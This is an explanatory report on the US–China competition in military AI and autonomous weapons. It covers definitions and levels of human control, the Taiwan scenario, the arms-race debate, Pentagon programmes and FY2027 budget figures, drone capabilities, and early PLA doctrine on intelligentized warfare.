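# The US–China military competition in autonomous weapons and AI

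## What the United States and China are competing over

The United States and China have the two largest military budgets in the world, and both are building artificial intelligence into their armed forces. This includes armed drones, uncrewed boats, software that helps officers find targets, and the kind of general AI models that civilians use for writing and programming. Each government cites the other as a reason for its efforts. American planners focus most on a possible Chinese attack on Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), are preparing for the United States to intervene in such a war.

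Public debate often treats all of this as a single "AI race". President Trump said in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins", which The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026) presents as a comment on economic rivalry. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has used the same image for military systems. In remarks quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and security, he argued that "speed wins" and that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment" between people and AI. How far such claims are true depends largely on which technology the speaker means.

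### Weapons, targeting software and general models

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by a human operator. The Pentagon uses nearly the same words in its governing policy, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. So does the International Committee of the Red Cross, as Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* explains. The definition depends on who selects the target, so a drone that navigates by itself to a map reference and then waits for a person to choose what to hit falls outside it.

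A decision-support system is software that sorts information or suggests targets or actions to people, who decide. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which gives officers a shared intelligence picture for targeting. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, made it a formal "program of record", a status that gives a project a settled place in the Pentagon's plans. In *Defining Autonomy* (2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue that the distinction between such software and a weapon is becoming less clear. If a program merges the sensor data, assigns the targets and sets the moment to strike without an operator's confirmation, they say, the program is the autonomous weapon and the drone is only its ammunition. They want the Pentagon to rewrite its definition of an autonomous weapon to reflect this.

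The Pentagon approved a revised targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. According to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the doctrine contrasts today's practice, "in which a human initiates actions", with future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

Companies train general AI models for civilian customers, and militaries then adopt them for analysis, planning and much else. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic fell out, partly over the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. The rivalry with China over general models is largely about computer chips. The United States has restricted exports of the most powerful AI chips since 2022, partly to keep them from the PLA. The Straits Times reports that at least seven Chinese university laboratories that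 support the armed forces have tried to obtain chips from the American firm Nvidia.

It is hard to say who is ahead in general AI. *AI and Arms Races*, from the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that people can support almost any conclusion by choosing selectively among research spending, business adoption and deployed systems, and that the leading companies are pursuing profit rather than building weapons. A country could lead in general models and still have few autonomous weapons, or the reverse. Evidence about chips and chatbots is therefore of little use in an argument about drones over the Taiwan Strait.

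### Degrees of human control

Military writers describe control by reference to a "loop" of decisions that runs from finding a target to attacking it.

With a human *in* the loop, a person approves each attack. The Altius, a drone made by the American firm Anduril, can recognise and track targets by itself, but the operator decides whether to strike, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). The Pentagon calls weapons controlled this way semi-autonomous. It also includes "fire and forget" missiles in this category, because a person has chosen what they will hit.

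A human *on* the loop supervises the weapon and can stop it. American warships have an automatic mode for air and missile defence, a type of system that has existed since at least the 1980s. Once the crew switches it on, it detects incoming missiles and fires without waiting for approval of each shot, because several may arrive at once from different directions. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first US policy on autonomous weapons, described this mode to the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 as a narrow zone of machine control that already exists. The crew can shut the system down, but with only seconds to act, they may not be able to do so in time.

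With a human *out of* the loop, no person is involved after launch. The Israeli Harpy, in use since the early 1990s, searches for enemy radar signals and dives onto the source without anyone choosing the particular radar. Autonomous weapons in the strict sense are therefore more than thirty years old, and the early ones did not use modern AI.

These categories are hard to separate in practice. Just Security points out that the Altius could plausibly carry out a whole attack alone, and that design choices and operating procedures keep it from doing so. Target selection can also be ambiguous. Under the Pentagon's policy, a semi-autonomous weapon may attack a "specific target group" that an operator has selected, such as a particular formation of tanks. Suppose a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks have since scattered for cover.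 If the drones then hunt for individual tanks across the area, it is unclear whether a person still selected the targets.

On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts adopted by consensus a report with a shared working description of autonomous weapons. China welcomed the report in preparatory talks for the Seventh Review Conference of the United Nations' Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular arms. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, had explained on the record how to read the description. A formation that the attackers identified counts as a specific group, but a class of objects from which the machine chooses does not, and a weapon that chooses this way is autonomous. What matters is what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, an Altius that could finish an attack alone might count as autonomous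 even if its operators approve every strike.

Neither government has bound itself to the strictest form of human control over autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states that, contrary to many news reports, American policy does not prohibit these weapons. The policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and officials have explained that "appropriate" varies with the weapon and the setting. Horowitz's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) complains that Pentagon officials and world leaders keep citing a human-in-the-loop rule that does not exist. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg in June 2026 that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", but this described a practice, which the department could change without breaking its own policy. China's defence ministry declared in March 2026 that the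 relevant weapons must remain under human control, a phrase at least as open to interpretation as the American one.

### Why Taiwan is the case planners use

China has never ruled out taking Taiwan by force. US law commits the United States to making defensive arms available to Taiwan but leaves open whether US forces would fight for it. Pentagon planners still assess their forces against a Chinese invasion or blockade, because that is the most demanding war they think they might have to join.

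Distance favours China in a war over Taiwan, because it would be fighting close to its own ports, airfields and repair yards. The Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest and nearer 180 along much of its length, so a landing ship can cross in well under a day. Guam, the nearest large base on American soil, is roughly 2,700 kilometres away. Sailing from there at 20 knots takes three days, and from Hawaii about nine. The American air base at Kadena, on the Japanese island of Okinawa, is much closer, but it is within easy range of Chinese missiles, and China's DF-26 ballistic missile can reach Guam too. The Chinese navy has more than 370 ships and submarines, by the Pentagon's 2024 count. The US Navy has somewhat fewer than 300, which are larger on average but have to cover the whole world.

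The Taiwan Strait helps the defender because an invading army has to cross it in ships that are slow, visible and hard to replace. American strategy for Taiwan therefore leans on deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it likely to fail rather than by threatening punishment afterwards, such as sanctions. Supporters of autonomous weapons argue that large numbers of attritable drones and boats, meaning ones cheap enough to lose, could sink much of an invasion fleet and could be in place near the strait before reinforcements arrive from Guam or Hawaii.

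Autonomy matters here because most drones still depend on a radio link to an operator. Electronic warfare, which jams or deceives the radio links, navigation signals and sensors that weapons depend on, can cut that link. CSIS describes the link as the one critical weakness that today's uncrewed systems share. A drone that can complete its attack without an operator keeps working when the link fails. China can also build such drones, and it has a very large drone industry to produce them. The geography does not determine which side would gain more from them.

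### Whether this is an arms race

One idea from international relations that runs through the debate is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to defend itself make another less secure and prompt it to arm. Drones that Washington buys to stop an invasion could also strike Chinese ports, and missiles that China buys to keep the US Navy away would also shield an invasion fleet.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when an act makes a conflict more severe by affecting the other side in a way nobody intended. For example, a commander might destroy a radar to clear a path for aircraft without knowing that the enemy relies on it for warning of a nuclear attack.

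"Arms race" is a narrower term than either. The political scientist Michael Wallace defined it in 1979 as abnormal growth in the military spending of two or more countries at the same time, driven by their rivalry rather than by domestic causes. The countries must have roughly comparable power and closely linked defence policies. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10 percent, sometimes as much as 25.

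*Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argued that, by that standard, there was no AI arms race. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and an outside estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 percent of the Pentagon's budget. In the October 2025 interview, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 percent and called the contest an "adoption competition". On this view, the advantage goes to the military that works out how to use AI, as armies once had to do with tanks and aeroplanes, and it can't be judged from budgets.

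AI research's 0.7 percent share of the budget is relevant to Wallace's test but does not settle it by itself, because the test concerns growth in total spending and a small share can grow very fast. On a budget of $700 billion, moving from 5 to 10 percent growth takes an extra $35 billion in a year, so $5 billion of AI research could have doubled without much effect on the total. Those proportions have since changed. The Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with $225 million, and the 2027 budget request sought about $54 billion for it, according to CSIS. That much money could affect the total if Congress grants it and if it is new money rather than existing programmes relabelled. It would still be evidence about the United States only.

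Those who keep the term "arms race" also point to imitation. *Mutually Automated Destruction* (2026), a New York Times article, uses the phrase "escalating global A.I. arms race" in its headline. The Congressional Research Service records that American officials have said the United States may be "compelled" to develop autonomous weapons if its competitors do. The new targeting doctrine's drafters wrote that adversaries' advances "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". In 2016 Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if rivals handed decisions to machines that were faster, even if their decisions were bad. Scharre takes that worry seriously and treats it as an example of the security dilemma. The dangers Scharre sees, fighting too fast for people to control and weapons fielded before they are fully tested, do not depend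 on any spending threshold. The disagreement over the label therefore matters less than it seems to, and the part most worth keeping is Wallace's requirement that rivalry be the cause.

Quotations from US officials cannot show whether competition with China explains what the United States builds, because an official who wants money for drones has every reason to mention China. It is harder to determine what the United States would have bought anyway, after watching the war in Ukraine and with a domestic industry eager to sell.

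It is even harder to establish whether the weapons would deter a war, because peace may last for other reasons. The political scientist Charles Glaser has argued that a buildup that makes a rival less secure can be worthwhile if it prevents an attack. It can also be self-defeating if the rival responds by building up its own forces.

Militaries cut corners on safety even without a foreign competitor. During development of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter, schedule pressure led the programme to carry out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 service members, and the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline for the rush. Evidence that competition between the United States and China makes either side less careful would have to show an effect beyond the ordinary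 pressure of budgets and deadlines.

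## American plans, budgets and deliveries

The American government's budgets, deadlines, contracts and shipments are better evidence of its motives than its speeches. If rivalry with China drives its purchases of autonomous weapons, they should continue under a new president, and forces in the Pacific should be among the first to receive the weapons. The weapons should also have enough range for a war over Taiwan and carry enough explosive to damage a ship.

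### From the Third Offset to Replicator

In November 2014 Chuck Hagel, then defence secretary, began a search for technologies that would offset the growing military strength of China and Russia. The Pentagon came to call it the Third Offset Strategy. The United States had relied on nuclear weapons in the 1950s to make up for the larger Soviet army, and on guided weapons and stealth aircraft from the 1970s. By 2014 China and Russia had accurate long-range missiles of their own. Robert Work, who led the effort, expected the next advantage to come from autonomy and from people working alongside machines.

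The Pentagon planned to spend about $18 billion on the strategy over five years from 2017, but set no target for the number of weapons to field. The strategy produced mostly prototypes. In an October 2016 test, three Navy fighters released 103 small drones called Perdix, which then flew together as a swarm. The longest-lived product was Project Maven, the forerunner of today's Maven Smart System, which Work launched in April 2017. Its first task was to sort through drone video from the counter-terrorism campaign against the Islamic State group. This was the strategy's first practical use, although officials had justified the strategy as a response to China and Russia.

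Congress set up the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. Its final report, published in March 2021, warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. Citing this competition, the report called for the armed forces to be "AI-ready" by 2025 and for at least $8 billion a year for defence research on AI. Industry had a large say in the commission. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired it, and its members included senior people from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google, which all sell computing to the government. The commission could only make recommendations, so it has no delivery record of its own.

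Kathleen Hicks, the deputy defence secretary under President Biden, announced Replicator in August 2023. She promised that the Pentagon would field thousands of attritable drones and drone boats within two years, and would learn to buy such weapons faster. The declared purpose was to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. Robertson (2025), in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*, traced the decision to two worries. One was that China could outbuild the United States in almost everything. The other was that soldiers in Ukraine were mostly buying and adapting drones from DJI, a Chinese company with about 90 percent of the consumer market, because American firms had little to offer them. Ukraine and China are therefore hard to separate as causes of Replicator, since the war exposed an American industrial weakness in an area where China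 was strong.

Replicator was to cost $1 billion, half in fiscal 2024 and half in fiscal 2025. Officials kept the details secret, citing China, which made the programme hard to check. Robertson (2024) reported in *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* that the Army would not discuss its share, and that the Navy corrected its own budget deputy, who had told reporters several times that the service's request included Replicator money. According to press reports, the armed forces had received hundreds of systems by the August 2025 deadline instead of the promised thousands.

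Some of the equipment was not ready. Video obtained by Reuters showed one drone boat stalling during a Navy test off California in the summer of 2025, and another running into it and vaulting over its deck. The Wall Street Journal reported that in an earlier exercise more than a dozen boats running Anduril software stopped responding and sat motionless in the water. In November 2025, Reuters reported that one of Anduril's Altius drones had fallen about 2,400 metres to the ground in an Air Force test in Florida. Anduril said that failures are a normal part of how it tests. The Cipher Brief's *The Pentagon's $54 Billion Bet on Autonomous Warfare*, an opinion article, blames unreliable hardware and supply bottlenecks for Replicator's late deliveries. The accidents are consistent with haste under Chinese pressure but do not establish it, because new weapons commonly fail in tests and these accounts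 do not compare the failure rate with that of programmes under less pressure.

### The programmes that followed

In late 2025 the Pentagon moved Replicator to Special Operations Command, which runs the country's commando forces, and renamed it the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, according to DroneXL (2026), a drone news site. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose, a military news site, that the group was meant to unify the department's efforts to mass-produce uncrewed systems. Its budget for fiscal 2026 was $225.9 million, less than half of what Hicks had planned for Replicator in each of its two years. The group also had work unrelated to China. Southern Command, which covers Latin America, set up its own drone command in 2026 and said the group's resources would help it fight drug traffickers.

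Hegseth began Drone Dominance in July 2025 with an order to supply ordinary combat units with cheap drones. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* that the effort centred on a plan to spend $1 billion on approximately 340,000 small drones over two years. That is about $2,900 per drone. The Army expected to deliver tens of thousands in 2026 and hundreds of thousands by 2027. Companies win orders by competing in trials. In September 2026 Vector, a startup from Utah, came fourth in the long-range strike category, which qualified it to build 5,000 drones, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*. By October Hegseth was talking of "hundreds of thousands" of one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves when they hit their targets, within the year and millions later.

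The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 focuses more on software and computing than on drones. Hegseth presented it at a SpaceX site in Texas, where he argued that a risk-averse culture had slowed the department's innovation, according to Fox Business' *Hegseth announces push to make US leader in AI, drones and space*. The strategy set up seven projects. One is Swarm Forge, in which elite units and technology companies test ways of fighting with AI. Another is GenAI.mil, which gives the department's staff access to commercial chatbots and was already running when Hegseth spoke. The strategy also requires officials to make new commercial models available within 30 days of their public release.

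Most of the money for this part of the plan is for computing. The fiscal 2027 request included $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure, several times more than any other AI item. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, lists $6.8 billion for building AI into weapons, workflows and other systems, and $2.3 billion for Maven and a related network for directing fire. Data centres can support a war against any enemy, as well as administrative work such as payroll, so these sums are weak evidence of which enemy the planners had in mind.

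On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced the Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters under a four-star officer that would combine the buying and use of drones across the armed forces. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command to fuse and enhance military drone ops* (Vincent, 2026) reports that he justified it by the war in Ukraine, which he said showed the need for a system built to adapt. A team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to set up the command. On 30 November its two leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, sent out a memo with nearer deadlines, including a nominee for commander by 7 January. The memo quotes a mission to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" while "winning the cost exchange". The mission statement does not mention China, as quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent,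 2026).

A command of this kind needs a law, but West and Strasiser wrote that Hegseth could delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass one. He may need to, because support in Congress looks weak, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*.

### Sorting out the fiscal 2027 figures

The Pentagon asked for $1.45 trillion for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) divides this into $1.1 trillion of discretionary money, which Congress grants in yearly spending bills, and $350 billion of mandatory money. The administration wanted to pass the mandatory part through reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by simple majority, so the Republicans would have needed no Democratic votes.

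Reports of the drone request range from $53.6 billion to $75 billion, and some of them use nearly identical numbers for different things.

| Sum | What it covers | Part that depended on reconciliation |
|---|---|---|
| $53.6 billion | The Drone Dominance request, with counter-drone systems | All of it |
| $54.6 billion | The same, plus what appears to be $1 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group in the regular budget | $53.6 billion |
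| $54.0 billion | Autonomous and remotely operated systems across the department, without counter-drone systems | $39.2 billion |
| $74.6 billion | The $54.0 billion, plus $20.6 billion for counter-drone systems | $53.6 billion |

The $53.6 billion consists of $16.9 billion to buy uncrewed systems, $14.4 billion for defences against drones, $13.5 billion for "contested logistics", $4.5 billion for software that lets machines work together and $4.3 billion for institutions and staff. Less than a third would buy drones. Oliverio treats the $53.6 billion as separate from the $50 billion or so that Hegseth requested through reconciliation in October 2026. They are probably the same money, because MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding to Regular* and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) both describe the $53.6 billion as part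 of the reconciliation request.

Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) gives the figure of $54.6 billion and assigns all of it to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. This is $1 billion more than the $53.6 billion, and the difference matches what the House committee later put in its regular spending bill for the group. Greenberg Traurig's $54.0 billion is a different total. It includes $39.2 billion from the Drone Dominance request, which equals the $53.6 billion minus the $14.4 billion for counter-drone systems. MeriTalk gives $20.6 billion for all counter-drone work. Together, the $54.0 billion and $20.6 billion make $74.6 billion, in line with the "over $74B" in the Department of War's *FY2027 Budget Request*. On this reading, the regular budget held about $21 billion for drones and defences against them, and 72 percent of the total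 depended on reconciliation.

The roughly 240-fold increase over 2026 that press reports emphasised for the group is misleading, because the two figures cover different things. The 2026 figure is one year's budget for a small office, while the Pentagon official who spoke to Task & Purpose said the 2027 request covers "all unmanned efforts", including maintenance and training, and can be spent over up to five years. Spread evenly over five years, the request would be about $11 billion a year. A better comparison is in the Department of War's announcement, which describes the $74 billion as triple the fiscal 2026 spending on drones and counter-drone technology. That implies roughly $25 billion in 2026, so much of the request was new money rather than existing programmes under a new label. The regular budget alone, at about $21 billion, would therefore have been smaller than total 2026 spending.

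### What Congress has done

By early December 2026, Congress had granted none of the $53.6 billion. The Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January, so the Republicans have almost no time to pass a reconciliation bill. On 5 December Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that reconciliation was no longer the way to get $1.5 trillion for defense, according to Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path To Get $1.5 Trillion Defense*.

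The two appropriations committees, which write the yearly spending bills, had disliked the plan from the start. House members called it "risky and uncoordinated", as MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill* reports, and their bill gives the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group $1 billion and the Pentagon's counter-drone task force $1.4 billion. The Senate bill provides $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group and $2 billion for the task force, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. The senators also moved nearly $69 billion of the administration's one-time requests, most of it for other weapons, into the regular budget. Their reason, according to the committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, was that almost a year after Congress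 passed about $150 billion of defence money through reconciliation in 2025, the Pentagon had committed only half of it.

Neither bill is law. The government is running on a stopgap measure that expires on 11 December, and Representative Joe Courtney expects Congress to extend it into March with exceptions for urgent programmes, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY '26*. Stopgaps generally hold spending near the previous year's level and block new programmes. The delay also affects contracts the Pentagon has already announced. *Pentagon task force, Army announce billions in counter-drone tech awards* (Lawrence, 2026) found that the Pentagon and the Army announced ten counter-drone awards worth billions of dollars in September but had committed only $50 million, less than 1 percent.

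Both committees want the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group to grow, but they disagree with the administration about how much and by what method. The House figure is more than four times the group's 2026 budget, and the Senate's additional money alone is thirteen times that budget. China is part of their reasoning. The senators list it first among adversaries, ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea, and their bill includes $1 billion for security partnerships with Taiwan and the Philippines, compared with $750 million for Ukraine. The initiative is named after the first island chain, the line of islands from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines that bounds China's near seas.

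### What has reached the troops

The fullest delivery record is for the Middle East. In a statement of 4 November 2026, reprinted in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026), the Pentagon reported delivering about $782 million of equipment during the year to Central Command, which runs operations there. It sent more than 1,300 one-way attack drones, more than 100 uncrewed boats and submarines, and more than 24,000 counter-drone systems, which made up about 94 percent of the items. The Pacific, European and other commands were to receive expanded deliveries afterwards.

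This order of delivery is only modest evidence against the idea that China comes first. The United States was at war with Iran in 2026, and any government would supply forces under fire before those that might have to fight later. The Middle East shipments also made up only roughly an eighth of the Pentagon's investment in uncrewed systems. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Delivers Over 25,000 Drones, Counter-Drone Systems to CENTCOM* reports that the Pentagon said the same day that it had invested more than $6 billion in these systems over the past year.

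The best-known of the new weapons is LUCAS, the Low-cost Unmanned Combat Attack System. SpektreWorks, a small Arizona company, developed it from the design of the Iranian Shahed-136, the one-way attack drone that Russia has fired at Ukrainian cities in large numbers. Each LUCAS costs about $35,000. Central Command announced in December 2025 that it had deployed the first American squadron of one-way attack drones, and the Navy has launched a LUCAS from the deck of the warship *Santa Barbara*. The squadron first used LUCAS in combat in early 2026, against Iran, during Operation Epic Fury. This showed that the Pentagon can take a cheap drone from design to combat quickly, which Replicator had mostly failed to do. But it was an easier test than a war with China would be, because American and Israeli aircraft were attacking Iran's air defences at the same time.

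Progress has been slower and steadier on drone wingmen, which the Air Force calls Collaborative Combat Aircraft. They fly alongside crewed fighters and take some of the risks for them. Prototypes from General Atomics and Anduril both flew in the second half of 2025, and in November 2026 General Kenneth Wilsbach, the Air Force chief of staff, listed teaming between the drones and the F-22 fighter among the service's recent advances. Newsinfo.ru's *В США затеяли перестройку военных сил*, a Russian news item, gives the goal as 500 or more aircraft by 2032 and about 1,000 later. The larger number agrees with what the Air Force said in 2023. For now, the aircraft remain under the Air Force, not the new command.

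The Army has given nearly 1,500 "launched effects", small drones that soldiers release from aircraft or vehicles, to eleven divisions and three task forces built for long-range fighting, Defense Daily reports. Drone boats have met more doubt. Congress's 2025 reconciliation law included autonomous vessels in a $29 billion shipbuilding package, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *SASC/HASC Defense Reconciliation Overview*. A year later the same committee drafted a bill that would restrict deliveries until the Navy explains how it plans to use the boats, according to Defense Daily's *Appropriators Offer Skepticism On $350B Defense Reconciliation Plan, 'Big Risk' For Key*. That condition suggests the Navy may not have decided exactly what role drone boats would play against a Chinese fleet.

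### Ukraine, Iran, cost and industry

The effort has continued under different names through the Obama, Trump and Biden presidencies and into Trump's second term. This continuity suggests a cause that does not depend on who is president, and China is the reason given most often. The Department of Defense's *DoD FY2026 Mandatory Funding Overview* lists China's "unprecedented military buildup" among the threats that its one-time funding would counter. According to Fakti.bg's *Trump calls for $1.5 trillion for the US military*, Trump said in California in December 2026 that he wanted that sum because China and other countries were developing their militaries quickly. The emphasis on China varies, though. In April 2026 the Air Force's leaders, Meink, Wilsbach and Saltzman (2026), told Congress that they did not "have the luxury of focusing on a single adversary", and pointed to recent operations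 that did not directly involve China.

The war in Ukraine explains American purchases of small drones better than competition with China does. The drones resemble those Ukrainian soldiers have used since 2022, and Hegseth cites Ukraine when he defends the reorganisation. European armies with no plans to fight China are buying similar ones. The United States would very probably have bought many of them even if China had been friendly, though it might have worried less about Chinese suppliers.

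There is a strong case that Iran prompted the rest of the deliveries. LUCAS copies an Iranian weapon, and the thousands of counter-drone systems went to bases within reach of Iranian drones. Benjamin Jensen, a specialist on future war at CSIS, told Task & Purpose that Iran had shown how $100,000 drones could destroy radars worth millions. The administration's talk of the "cost exchange" comes from the same experience. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, so a defender who fires one at each cheap drone spends far more than the attacker. This problem is most pressing against China, which can build more drones than Iran or Russia, but it would push the Pentagon towards cheaper weapons even without a Chinese threat.

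Industry's influence is harder to measure. Palmer Luckey, a co-founder of Anduril, was a special guest at Hegseth's speech in September. He and Elon Musk, whose companies sell to the Pentagon, will help direct a new project about which technologies the armed forces should master next. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the spending plan would keep factories active over several years while avoiding overproduction. This evidence shows that sellers have a place in setting the requirements, but not that companies changed what the Pentagon bought.

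Lobbying may help older weapons more than drones. The Senate bill adds about $4.1 billion for 25 more F-35 fighters, whose suppliers are spread across most American states, compared with the additional $3 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. If contractors' power were the main force behind the drone programmes, Congress would probably have funded them sooner.

### Range and payload

A drone's range limits which wars it can be used in, regardless of which enemy officials name in speeches. The approximate figures below come mostly from manufacturers and the Air Force.

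| System | Reach | What it carries | Use in a war over Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small attack drone of the Drone Dominance type | 10–20 km | A warhead of a few kilograms | Only for troops already on Taiwan or a nearby island |
| Switchblade 600, bought for Replicator | 40 km | An anti-tank warhead | Landing craft close to shore |
| LUCAS | 700–800 km | About 18 kg | Radars, parked aircraft, lightly built ships |
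| Corsair drone boat | 1,800 km | About 450 kg | Scouting, or attacking ships in the strait |
| Drone wingman | More than 1,300 km out and back | Air-to-air missiles | Fighting beside crewed jets based in Japan |

The small drones have far too little range for the Pacific unless someone carries them there first. A drone with a range of 20 kilometres launched from Taiwan could not hit an invasion fleet until the ships had crossed most of the strait. Taiwanese soldiers, or US Marines already on an island, could make good use of the drones at that point, but a force coming from Guam could not. Most of what the Pentagon is buying, by number, therefore suits a land war like the one in Ukraine.

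LUCAS has the range but a light warhead, because its payload is only 18 kilograms. The Long Range Anti-Ship Missile, which American aircraft carry to sink warships, has a warhead of about 450 kilograms and costs around $3 million. For the same money, the United States could buy about 85 LUCAS drones, which together carry about 1,500 kilograms. Against radars or parked aircraft, many small hits could be more useful than one large one, and the defender has to shoot at every drone. The drones are poorly suited to sinking a large landing ship because each hit is so small.

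Speed is another difficulty. LUCAS flies at well under 200 kilometres an hour, so it takes around four hours or more to cover 700 kilometres. In that time, a ship moving at 15 knots travels over 100 kilometres. The drone would need either updated directions in flight, over a radio link that China would try to jam, or the ability to find the ship by itself. In the Pacific, autonomy would matter most for finding moving ships. Strikes on Iran's fixed bases and launch sites did not require autonomy, because an attacker can program their positions before launch.

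The wingmen and the larger drone boats look much more like responses to China. A fighter drone with a radius of 1,300 kilometres could fly from Okinawa to Taiwan and back, a range that neither Ukraine's front line nor a campaign against drug traffickers requires. The request for contested logistics also suggests a focus on China. At $13.5 billion, it is a quarter of the Drone Dominance request and almost as much as the amount for the drones themselves. Contested logistics means supplying forces while an enemy attacks the ships and aircraft that carry their fuel and ammunition, which is hardest across the Pacific.

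The public breakdown gives only a total for the remaining $16.9 billion, not the important split between short-range and long-range systems. The 340,000 small drones cost only $1 billion, so they could make up most of the units while long-range systems took most of the money. The drone budget also excludes some weapons meant for the Pacific. The Senate bill provides $1.5 billion for more Long Range Anti-Ship Missiles and a related land-attack missile, but lists them under munitions. The anti-ship missile can search for its target ship without a radio link, so it can act more independently than many of the remotely flown drones that the Pentagon counts as part of its autonomy effort.

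## Chinese military writing, purchases and displays

China publishes one defence spending figure a year with almost no breakdown, so outsiders cannot trace its drone spending from budget request to delivery as they can for the United States. They rely on what PLA officers write, what PLA units ask companies to supply, and what the leadership displays in parades. If China's programme is mainly a reaction to the United States, Chinese military writers should give that reason when they write for one another, the PLA should buy systems that counter American strengths, and its new efforts should follow American ones. If the PLA is mainly solving its own problems, it should spend heavily on things it would need even without an American rival.

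### How intelligentized warfare entered doctrine

Chinese doctrine describes three overlapping stages of military modernization. Mechanization supplies modern tanks, ships and aircraft, and informatization links them through digital networks. Intelligentization applies AI to the data from those networks and to some of the weapons. The PLA calls the resulting way of fighting "intelligentized warfare", in which weapons, command and logistics all use AI.

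The idea entered national policy in July 2017, when China's cabinet published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Most of the plan dealt with the economy. *China's Military AI Wish List*, by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes the plan's guidance for the armed forces to use AI in command decisions, wargaming and defence equipment. In October 2017 Xi Jinping, who heads both the Communist Party and the armed forces, told a party congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization. The 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Under the five-year plan that began in 2021, the PLA was to pursue all three stages together.

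Bresnick (2024), in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, found that the PLA had published no official concept for fighting an intelligentized war and had deliberately kept the definition vague. More detailed ideas come from officers and engineers writing in journals and newspapers, and the PLA may never adopt them.

*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, reviews more than 100 Chinese articles on military AI. The articles appeared in 16 academic journals and the military press between January 2024 and July 2025. Most concern the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to destroying it. These writers want AI used at every step so that the PLA can strike before an opponent reacts.

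Two officers from an air defence brigade in the Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, used the language of delivery apps to describe how this might work. Commanders would post a list of targets in real time. Decision-support software would compare the available weapons, assign each target to one of them and complete the kill chain by itself. Bondar and Mande of CSIS want the Pentagon to treat a similar kind of program as an autonomous weapon.

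Such a system would need to combine data from land, sea, air and space, keep its networks working under electronic warfare, and include weapons that coordinate with one another. Major General Zeng Haiqing has written of cheap uncrewed vehicles that divide up the work among themselves and overwhelm the enemy's defences. Army, navy and air force units also report using AI in their warehouses, and some authors imagine humanoid robots that repair equipment at the front with 3D printers.

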